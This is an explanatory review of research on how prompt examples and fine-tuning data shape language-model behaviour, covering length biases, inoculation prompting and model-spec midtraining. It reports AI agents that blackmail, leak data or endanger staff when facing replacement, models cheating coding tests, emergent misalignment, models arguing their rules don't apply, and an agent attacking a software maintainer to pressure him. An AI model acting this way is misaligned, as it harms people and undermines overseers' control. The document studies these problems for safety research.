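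*In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (Schoch and Ji, 2025) gives evidence that models can learn from examples to associate a text's length with its label. The researchers chose 16 examples so that one label went with the shortest texts and the other with the longest. Models from five families then did worse on texts that didn't fit this pattern. The effect generally began at around eight examples and grew with more. On one dataset, an average difference of about three words between the labels was enough to produce it. Among models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, the larger ones were not consistently better or worse.

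The clearest length effects came from tasks designed to be difficult, such as telling whether two sentences with nearly the same words also have the same meaning. A model is probably more likely to rely on an easy feature like length when the intended one is hard to detect, which may explain the apparent conflict with the finding that models rely on sentiment more than length. Length therefore needs the most attention in tasks that are hard for the model. Schoch and Ji also used the effect to correct a model that had acquired a length bias in fine-tuning. They gave it examples with the opposite pairing of length and label.

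Wording can mislead in the same way, even when every example is correct. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 32 labelled film reviews to change their sentiment. For example, "I can say" that a film is wonderful became "I can't say" that it is, and the label changed from positive to negative. The prompt also stated that the task was sentiment analysis. With all 32 examples rewritten, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary reviews fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. Replacing examples with neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east" reduced accuracy only mildly, so the larger drop wasn't simply a failure to identify the task. The researchers suggest that so many negations led the models to treat ordinary reviews as if they also contained a reversal.

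The largest recent models in the study, from the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 families, were almost unaffected, though smaller models from those families still lost some accuracy. The position of the rewritten examples also mattered, but its effect varied by model. When 28 of the 32 examples were rewritten, Llama 2 7B scored 58.1% if the rewritten ones came last and 70.1% if they came first, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.8% if they came last and 85.2% if they came first. Because no position is safe for every model, trying several orders is better than following a rule about where the best examples should go.

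The evidence on difficulty began with *Are Human-Generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-Context Learning?* (Li, Wang and Li, 2023), in which GPT-3.5 wrote its own worked examples before answering a question. The researchers observed that some examples were correct but too easy, and that the model then underestimated the difficulty of the question that followed. This observation rests on very few cases, since only two of the 20 wrong arithmetic answers they inspected followed examples that were all correct. Their programming results fit the explanation but don't prove it. The model's example programs were slightly shorter than the reference solutions (about 7 lines compared with 7.8), and performance fell slightly as the number of examples grew.

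*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) gave models eight worked examples of finding the hypothesis that best explains a set of observations. Examples with as many levels of categories as the test question improved results on questions with three or four levels. Examples with only one level brought no significant improvement. Easy examples may therefore waste space in the prompt more often than they make results worse.

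Format and tone are the features that people most often want a model to copy. Min and colleagues found that when a model wasn't given the possible labels, examples with random English words as labels worked better than examples with no labels, so the layout was useful. The advice on tone comes mainly from practice. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the company's guide to its Claude models, describes examples as one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure. It recommends varying them enough that the model doesn't pick up unintended patterns. Removing headings and bullet points from the rest of the prompt can also reduce their number in the answers.

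### Whether reasoning models still need examples

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, which reduces the need to show them how. In *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), adding examples to the prompt made such models less accurate in tests of five open models. The examples were similar problems with full solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, three examples lowered accuracy by 4% to 8%. Accuracy also fell for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters.

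Wang and colleagues identify two causes. In some cases, the model treated a similar problem as the same one. One example, about arranging the digits 1 to 8, split them into two groups that each added up to about 18. The test question used the same digits but was about divisibility by 22, and the model wrongly copied the sum of 18. In other cases, the model missed a method that would have helped, such as listing every forbidden combination.

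One remedy is to have the model compare the example problem with the new one, write down which methods carry over, and then solve the new problem without seeing the example's solution. This raised the AIME score of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model by 12 points compared with using no examples. OpenAI's o1-mini gained only 2.7 points.

Results for newer models are mixed. Qiu and colleagues tested several on hard logic puzzles with eight correct, worked examples. The examples raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from 82.0% to 87.1% but lowered Gemma-4-31B's from 87.3% to 85.9%. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested three recent commercial models on a task in which fruit names stood for places in a hidden layout. With reasoning off or low, the stronger models improved substantially when given examples, and GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy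 with 32 examples. In the earlier comparison of descriptions with examples, some current models also used examples well with reasoning on.

The difference may come from whether the examples contain information the model lacks. A model can't deduce an arbitrary layout, a house style or a company's categories, so examples of those remain useful. Worked solutions to mathematics problems mostly show a capable model how to do something it can already do, and it can copy details from them by mistake.

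The laboratories' advice has moved partly in this direction. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for its older o-series models, recommends trying a prompt without examples first and, if the requirements are complex, adding a few that closely match the instructions. OpenAI's later guide to GPT-5.5 recommends starting with the smallest prompt that does the job. Its current guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, relies on written instructions but suggests a reference image for visual details that are hard to describe.

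Anthropic still recommends examples but puts less emphasis on quantity. In October 2025, it advised users to include three to five and said that more examples meant better performance. By June 2026, its guide still recommended three to five and suggested asking Claude to check them for relevance and diversity. The current version gives no number and asks for "a few well-crafted examples". For reasoning models, Anthropic recommends presenting each example as a problem, the method to apply and the expected answer. This resembles the remedy in *From Harm to Help* because each example states the method, so the model doesn't have to extract it from a long solution.

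## Preparing example conversations for fine-tuning a language model

Fine-tuning examples have the same incidental features as examples in a prompt, such as length and tone, but their effects persist across conversations. They also convey what their writer is like. Suppose a shop fine-tunes a model on a thousand refund replies that one employee wrote in 2019. The replies show the refund rules, but they also reflect the employee's temperament and honesty, and the year they were written. The model can adopt this whole character and answer as that employee would, even on subjects the examples never mention.

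### Old bird names

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 short exchanges. In each one, the user asked for the name of a bird species and the assistant gave a name that was used in the 19th century but isn't today. After three passes through these examples, the model behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. It gave the number of US states as 38 and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

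Other narrow sets of examples had similar effects. A model that learned the old German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. One that learned to name only Israeli dishes gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Another model learned the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the later films. When a prompt set the year to 1984, as in the first film, the model adopted the malevolent goals of that film's Terminator. Those goals weren't in any of the examples, so they must have come from what the model had already learned about the character.

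The effect is much weaker in small open models. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues repeated the bird experiment with two of them in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026). After training on 600 examples with archaic names, at most 10% of the models' answers to general questions sounded like the 19th century. In a larger test, the rate was at most 4.9%, whether all the names were archaic or all were still in use. At such low rates, it is hard to tell a faint persona from errors by the language model that judged the answers. The comparison is also less clear because both sets of names came from the same book, published in 1838.

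### Why the model learns a whole persona

Betley, Cocola and colleagues explain the result in Bayesian terms. After fine-tuning, the assistant could have a modern persona, a broad 19th-century persona, or a narrow one that belongs to the 19th century only when the subject is birds. If D stands for the examples, the first two compare as

P(broad | D) / P(modern | D) = [P(D | broad) / P(D | modern)] × [P(broad) / P(modern)]

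Suppose a modern assistant would give an archaic name one time in a hundred, and a 19th-century one would do so half the time. Each example then favors the 19th-century persona by 50 to 1, and ten independent examples favor it by about 10¹⁷ to 1. With 208 of them, the evidence would outweigh even a very strong prior for the modern assistant.

The narrow persona gives exactly the same answers about birds as the broad one, so the examples can't separate those two, however many there are:

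P(broad | D) / P(narrow | D) = P(broad) / P(narrow)

Under the size principle, 208 bird questions in a row would be evidence for the narrow persona. But fine-tuning normally trains a model to predict only the answers, not the choice of questions, so which persona it learns depends on its prior. GPT-4.1's original training included many texts by 19th-century speakers, and presumably none by people who were modern except when naming birds. Brief fine-tuning on a small dataset is also unlikely to move a model far from the kinds of speaker it can already represent. The researchers cite related work by Turner and colleagues on harmful medical advice, in which a narrow version of the bad behaviour was more complex than a broad one, in that it needed larger weight changes to fit the data equally well.

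The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and they don't offer it as a way to predict the effects of another dataset. But it suggests that examples with modern answers on other subjects should help, because they are evidence against the broad persona but not the narrow one. For the shop, that would mean adding recent conversations about deliveries and repairs to the old refund replies.

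### Insecure code and implied intent

Examples can imply an attitude as well as a time period. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, for instance recommending illegal acts or asserting that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. The rate rose to about 50% with GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect. The researchers first reported the phenomenon in February 2025 and named it emergent misalignment.

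Their most informative control used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code, for example to teach a class. Models trained on this version showed no similar misalignment, so the code alone can't have caused the difference. The researchers hypothesize that the assistant's perceived intent matters. Giving flawed code to someone who wanted working code suggests malice, while giving it to a teacher who asked for it is helpful.

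Examples can cause misalignment even when a reviewer searching for dangerous content would find none. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models to express unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for "out-of-tune recorder solos". This caused some misalignment, but training on popular tastes did not.

A later experiment by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, qualifies the teaching result. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the version with the teaching requests, then put unrelated questions into a prompt about preparing materials for a class. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but almost never did so when asked the same questions without that prompt. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the prompt, and GPT-4o reached only 0.3%. Stating an innocent purpose therefore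 removed most of the effect, but in GPT-4.1 some of it remained in contexts that resembled the training data.

### The same effect from a prompt

Worked examples in a prompt can also cause broad misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) tested models from the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen families. With 16 narrow examples of bad behaviour in the prompt, the models gave misaligned answers to harmless, unrelated questions between 1% and 24% of the time, depending on the model and the subject. Two examples were sometimes enough. Larger models were usually more susceptible, and reasoning before answering didn't reliably protect them.

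Afonin and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the model's safety training and its tendency to follow the context. An instruction to prioritise safety lowered the rate, and an instruction to prioritise the context raised it. This explanation differs from the Bayesian one but is compatible with it. A model might infer from the examples that the speaker is malicious, and the conflict might then affect whether it continues in that speaker's voice.

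### Requesting the unwanted trait

If implied intent causes the problem, changing what the examples imply should help, even if the answers stay the same. In inoculation prompting, developers change the training examples to include an instruction that requests the unwanted trait, then remove that instruction when they deploy the model.

Tan and colleagues demonstrated inoculation with short mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 answered in Spanish and in capitals. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. When the added instruction was about capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

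The mechanism resembles what statisticians call explaining away, in which one cause accounts for an observation and so makes it weaker evidence for any other cause. The Spanish answers would normally be evidence that this assistant speaks Spanish, but here the instruction accounts for them. Training usually measures error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct text. If the model initially gives a Spanish opening a probability of 0.001, the error is 6.9. If the instruction raises that probability to 0.95, the error falls to 0.05, and the opening contributes little to the weight update. The model still learns to write in capitals because they remain improbable even with the instruction.

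Two of Tan and colleagues' experiments support this explanation. In one, an instruction that resembled an effective one but didn't mention the flaws in the code failed to prevent emergent misalignment. In the other, they taught a small model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then protected against learning Spanish about as well as the explicit instruction did, although a similar association between "Alice" and writing in capitals worked less well.

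The technique can also correct a known spurious correlation. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned the ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and all others scored 2 or less. The test data reversed this pattern. When an instruction during training told the model to score ambiance reviews higher, it recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation, at least with the best wording. Instructions that named the wrong feature, such as food, worked much less well. The technique is therefore a way to deal with a lopsided dataset without collecting new examples.

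The wording of an instruction matters a great deal. In a test about agreeing with users too readily, one instruction told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct. Replacing "behave" with "respond" made it far less effective. Wichers and colleagues recommend trying candidate instructions on the model before fine-tuning and choosing the one that brings out the unwanted trait most strongly. In four of five cases, the strength of this effect correlated with how well the instruction later protected against the trait (coefficients from 0.57 to 0.90). The method didn't help in the fifth case, where the model hadn't learned to follow instructions.

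Developers also have to know what to inoculate against. Betley, Cocola and colleagues expect that inoculation would work on their personas, but few people preparing a list of birds would think to add "You live in the 19th century" to it.

### When the trait comes back

Research in 2026 showed that inoculation often ties a trait to certain contexts instead of removing it. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on bad advice, with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" as the inoculation. One of the models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) and 48.1% of the time with the training instruction restored. The high rate is unsurprising because that instruction openly calls for malice. It is more worrying that Dubiński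 and colleagues found that innocent prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", could also bring out misalignment in an inoculated GPT-4.1, though not in the original model.

It is difficult to guess which prompts will do this. Kwon and colleagues compared the internal state that each prompt produced in the model with the average state during the inoculated training. The closer the two were, the more misaligned the answers tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.77 in the two models. Similarity between the texts of the prompts had weaker correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. For a model inoculated against capital letters, text similarity did not help predict misalignment, while internal similarity still had a correlation of about 0.9. Searching for suspicious keywords in users' prompts is therefore a poor safeguard.

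Ordinary examples can hide a trait in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of helpful conversations and insecure code, with the code making up 20% of the data. Under 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when the system prompt asked for answers in a code template. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code was more effective, with a rate of 0.41% when the template was used.

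Clarke and colleagues found cases where adding ordinary examples strengthened an unwanted persona. In small models, training on archaic bird names alone had little effect. Adding modern names raised the rate of 19th-century answers from 8.1% to 71.9% in one model, but only for prompts that shared a feature with the archaic examples. They attribute this to the contrast that ordinary examples supply. When every training request has the feature, the persona could depend on either the feature or the task. Examples with the same task but neither the feature nor the persona are evidence that it depends on the feature. This complicates the remedy that the Bayesian account suggests, because modern examples can keep a persona out of general conversation while strengthening it for prompts that share the feature.

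Training a model on its own answers can reduce the problem. After GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers, repeating the inoculation instruction led to misalignment 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written the answers itself, and 21.6% of the time if another model had. Harmless variants of the instruction had no effect. But Dubiński and colleagues saw no comparable benefit from self-written answers in one of the other models they tested.

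Another option is to replace the instruction with a temporary set of extra weights. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, trained these weights to express the unwanted trait, attached them while the model learned its task, then removed them. In three set-ups where unwanted traits returned after inoculation prompting, the simplest version of this method left none that the researchers could find. It also worked for traits that no prompt could bring out. However, it preserved less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting did, and the overall comparison was very uncertain.

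### Goblins outside their persona

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The reward OpenAI used to train this personality had favored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked.

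OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as mentions of goblins became more common with the prompt, they also increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Fine-tuning examples probably helped spread them, because OpenAI reused some of the models' answers as demonstrations for later training. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI had to use an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins in its answers.

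### Predicting how far a trait will spread

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, used goblins to investigate why some traits stay in the context where a model learned them and others don't. They propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour in every context, plus local personas for particular prompts. Training under a prompt that evokes something close to the default persona changes that persona, so the trait spreads to other contexts, while training under a more distinctive prompt mostly changes a local persona.

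They fine-tuned two small models on four behaviours, each under 15 different system prompts, which made 120 fine-tuned models in all. For each one, they calculated

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

For example, one model learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, a narrowness of only 16.6 points. Before training, the researchers also measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal state from its default. This distance correlated positively with narrowness, averaging 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

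Changing the distance affected how far a learned behavior spread. The researchers first trained a model to answer under a playful prompt as it would by default. When the model then learned to cheat on coding tasks under that prompt, the cheating spread completely, and its narrowness fell from 18.5 points to about zero. Earlier training can also have this effect by accident. After a model learned about goblins under its default prompt, flattery it later learned under other prompts spread further.

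In these experiments, models that learned to mention goblins under the playful prompt mostly did so only under that prompt, with a narrowness of 61.9 points. At OpenAI, where the training was longer, used rewards and reused the models' answers, the habit spread beyond the prompt. The distance measure can help rank prompts, but Zhao and colleagues warn against using it to estimate how much a given trait will spread.

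They also used the idea to limit spread, by adding a penalty for any change in the model's behaviour under its default prompt. With this penalty, goblins appeared in 4.5% of answers under other prompts, down from 39.4%. In a reinforcement learning test where a model could cheat on coding problems, it cheated 42% to 55% of the time after ordinary training and 23% to 45% after inoculation. With the penalty, it cheated at most 0.2% of the time and kept most of its gain in accuracy.

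Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied spread between subjects instead of between prompts. They trained five small models on unsafe advice or flattery in one subject, such as medicine, and measured the same trait in others, such as home repairs. The two rates followed the relationship

Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

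where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would then give unsafe repair advice 31% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the repair rate would rise to 54%.

For each pair of subjects, all five models lay close to one line. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the usual safeguards against overfitting mostly moved a model along that line, so these changes reduced the spread only by weakening what the model learned. Training only the last three layers did change the line for unsafe advice. The slope from medicine to home repairs was 0.37 with the last three layers and 0.63 with the first three. Flattery spread almost fully regardless of which layers the researchers trained.

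Predictions for a model left out of the calculation explained a median of 94% of the variation for flattery and 67% for unsafe advice. Someone who has already measured a trait in a few models can therefore roughly forecast it in the next one. Both methods are useful only once somebody has thought of the trait.

### Reviewing a dataset

A dataset's side effects are hard to predict from reading it. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine-learning researchers to do this for 64 datasets. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time. Ye and colleagues also mention a case outside experiments, in which training data about business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Anthropic discovered this only after releasing the model.

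A review can combine several checks:

1. Read a random sample of answers and write down who would talk like this. Note the period, the country, and what the speaker seems to want from the user. If the shop's employee often invented reasons to refuse a refund, the examples demonstrate dishonesty as well as the refund rules. Then ask a strong language model to list likely side effects, since it may notice something that people miss.

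2. Record who wrote each example, including which model. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that training on number sequences from a misaligned model could cause misalignment, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Reading the examples can't reveal a trait of this kind. Such hidden transfer requires the two models to have the same starting point, so examples from an unrelated model carry less of this particular risk.

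3. Tabulate formats, topics and sources against the behaviour in the answers, as for the robot recordings. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes models that learned to reject false claims and then rejected true ones too. Removing some of the rejections, or adding examples that accepted true claims, reduced the error. The models still rejected over 90% of false claims.

4. If the task requires strange answers, put the real reason for them in the request. If it doesn't, rewrite or remove them. Cutting out single words may not be enough. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, deliberately added traits such as formality and cheerfulness to training data, and found that deleting parts of the text was less reliable for broad traits than for narrow ones.

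5. Use inoculation for a known trait that runs through examples too valuable to lose. Test several wordings on the original model first.

6. Review the final mixture, not only its parts, and look for any name, layout or system prompt that appears only with the strange answers. After training, ask questions on unrelated subjects both in a plain prompt and in the format of the examples. Put the same questions to a model trained on ordinary answers to the same requests.

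7. Before using the model's answers as new examples, compare its favorite words and phrases with those of the previous version. An increase that seems harmless in one answer can grow with each round of training.

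## Adding the reasons behind the examples

Suppose the shop's refund replies never ask for a receipt when the claim is under £10. The shop might skip the check because it costs more than the refund, or because it trusts its customers. Both reasons fit every reply, but they lead to different answers when one customer sends thirty small claims in a week. More replies of the same kind wouldn't show which reason applies, but the shop could explain it.

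In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give a model the explanation before the examples. A model spec is a document describing how a developer wants its model to behave and, often, why. After pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, the researchers train the model on a large and varied set of generated documents that discuss the spec. They then fine-tune it on example conversations. Inoculation prompting also affects how a model interprets its examples, but it does this by attaching an instruction to each one.

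In the experiment with old bird names, two personas fit the examples equally well, so which one the model adopted depended on its prior. Training on documents is an attempt to set that prior in advance.

### The cheese experiment

Li and colleagues demonstrated the method with conversations in which the assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone with these tastes might value things that are cheap and easy to find, favour American culture, or just like those cheeses.

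The researchers wrote two specs, one attributing the cheese preferences to affordability and the other to pro-American values. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about the first spec and another on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations. The first model then favored affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

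The documents alone could have caused this, since a model trained on a lot of text about affordability may favour cheap things whatever it later learns about cheese. Li and colleagues therefore also tested models that had the documents and general instruction training but no cheese conversations, and these models showed the intended values less often.

An independent group found a less consistent effect. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models, as closely as the published materials allowed. They calculated whether the documents and the cheese conversations achieved more together than the sum of their separate effects:

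interaction = T(both) − T(documents only) − T(cheese only) + T(neither)

where T is how often a model shows the value in question. Suppose a model favours affordable things 30% of the time with neither kind of training, 45% with the documents only, 35% with the cheese only, and 65% with both. Two separate effects would add up to 50%, so the interaction is 15 points. If the documents tell the model how to read the cheese examples, the interaction should be positive.

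The interaction was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. The Llama model had an interaction of 16 points for pro-American values but none for affordability, while Mistral's Nemo had 20 points for affordability and almost none for pro-American values. Each case comes from a single training run, so some of the variation may be chance. Still, an explanation doesn't reliably determine what a small model learns from ambiguous examples.

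### Agents that face replacement

Li and colleagues also tested the method on agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent takes harmful actions to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model works as a company's email agent and reads in its messages that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by, for example, leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. The training conversations were much simpler, each with one question, one answer and no tools.

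The spec for this experiment explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The table shows how often the models took harmful actions, and the results when Baines and colleagues measured the released models again.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Measured again | Qwen3-32B | Measured again |
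|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instruction training | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents first, then those conversations | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The results for Qwen2.5-32B hold up well. For Qwen3-32B, the documents lowered the rate only from 14% to 11% in the second measurement, so most of the model's improvement in that measurement came from the conversations.

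More conversations can also make up for missing documents. Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach the same rate of harmful actions. Qwen3-32B needed about 10 times fewer when the conversations included written reasoning. But with enough of those conversations, Qwen3-32B's rate approached zero with or without the documents, and the test can't show any difference beyond that point. This comparison used one training run per condition. The documents also added 41 million tokens (pieces of words), so they reduced the number of conversations needed but not the total amount of training text.

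### Bare rules, explained rules and subrules

A developer can make a spec more informative by explaining its rules or adding more. Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five core rules. One stated only the rules, another explained the values behind each rule, and a third divided each rule into many subrules. The second and third were equally long, and all three had the same amount of training text.

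Explanations and subrules both reduced harmful actions, but explanations did more to prevent policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, policy misuse fell from 20% with rules alone to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3-32B, the corresponding rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

A later experiment found almost no benefit from reasons. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on three versions of a constitution, another name for such a document. Each version had five rules, including ones to avoid harm, be honest and favour America. The first version gave no reasons, and the second gave as its reason that the constitution assigned the rules. The third derived the other four rules from the one about America. Its reason for not helping with serious harm, for example, was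 that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers instead of supplying examples, to encourage harmful answers to requests rewritten as maths problems. All three versions of the model learned to give harmful answers about equally often. In 92% of those answers, these models first argued that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. One model argued that a shiv, an improvised knife, is "just a small weapon". The reasons in the third constitution didn't make such arguments less common.

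Two differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the model for breaking its rules, a much harder test than Li and colleagues used. Their reason for avoiding harm also has little to do with why harming people is wrong, so a model could accept it and still consider a particular harm unimportant. But the three constitutions had only one training run each, all on the same 20-billion-parameter model, so small differences could have gone unnoticed.

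### Refusals with and without reasons

The example answers can also include the reasons behind them. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4. They gave the model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model took the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

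The researchers first generated thousands of similar scenarios, had the model respond, and kept about 10,000 responses in which it declined the unethical option. Training on these responses lowered the rate only to 15%, even though every example showed the right choice in a situation much like the test.

They then generated responses with an extra instruction in the prompt and removed the instruction before training. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about uncertainty and respect society's rules. The choices were still correct, but the responses now discussed the ethical considerations behind them. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

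A smaller, very different dataset worked equally well. In its conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. In one example, a security engineer at a power company asks whether to let automated defences act more widely without human approval. Claude declines to choose a threshold, asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, and suggests requiring human approval only for actions that could seriously disrupt service.

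The dataset of advice conversations had 3 million tokens, compared with about 30 million and 85 million in the two sets of scenarios. Training on it gave results as good as the larger scenario set on the tests, and better results on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. Since the advice conversations look little like the tests, the improvement is less likely to depend on the model recognising a familiar scenario.

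### Whether the reasons made the difference

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that models learn more from reasons than from correct choices alone, but their better examples also differed in other ways. Claude had rewritten every answer in the advice dataset to follow Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without that step, training reduced the rate of unethical choices only from 22% to 19%. The rewriting may have added better reasons, but it could also have made the answers clearer, more cautious or more consistent.

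The first 10,000 refusals also had a disadvantage unrelated to reasons. The model already gave these answers without help, so training on them may have changed little. The extra instruction produced answers the model was less likely to give by itself, so the model had more to learn from them.

A cleaner test would replace only the reasons in the rewritten answers with equally careful text about something else. Kutasov and colleagues don't report such a comparison. Their closest one used a spec with subrules, which was as long as the spec with explanations and achieved part of the same benefit. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from detail of any kind.

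Another limitation is that a perfect test score can hide other problems. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment test, while the earlier Opus 4 blackmailed people up to 96% of the time. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

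The public scenarios may no longer reveal much about current models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran two of them on four newer models from three companies, with only three attempts per condition, and no model took the harmful action. The paper suggests that developers now train their models to refuse these well-known scenarios and recommends harder, less public ones.

The underlying problem also occurs outside simulations. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. After a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

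The two studies that support giving reasons aren't fully independent either. Li and colleagues did their study through Anthropic's fellows programme, and three of the five also worked on *Teaching Claude Why*.

### When other researchers tried it

Baines and colleagues ran the most thorough outside test of training on documents first. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading ships. The clerk could choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that shares out work fairly. The researchers trained models on documents describing either clerks who maximised profit or clerks who followed the charter, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

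When the motives later conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, chose the charter's crew 90% of the time after the charter documents and the cheapest crew 92% of the time after the profit documents. This is the same effect as in the cheese result, but much clearer and in a larger model.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that contradicted the documents. The model trained on the charter followed it only 13% of the time, and the model trained on profit chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. When asked, the charter model still endorsed the charter as much as before.

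An ideal learner might have switched as well. Suppose a clerk who follows the charter picks the cheapest crew by mistake 2% of the time, while a clerk who maximises profit picks it 98% of the time. Each contradictory example then favours profit by 49 to 1, and the other 8,028 examples don't offset this because they fit both motives. Together, the contradictory examples would outweigh documents that only set a prior. Anyone who relies on written reasons should therefore search the examples for the few that contradict those reasons.

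The same thing happened more gradually in the test with the email agent. When Baines and colleagues made 2% of the conversations contradict the spec, Qwen2.5-32B's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% with the documents, compared with 65% without them. When 20% of the conversations contradicted the spec, the model trained on the documents returned to its original rate of 67%.

Documents were also a weak substitute for demonstrations. The fine-tuning examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. The charter documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in a smaller Gemma model. The improvement was smaller when the documents described those two clauses in general terms, without worked cases. In a second experiment, with an invented programming language, fine-tuning on some of the language's rules made models less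 likely to use the others.

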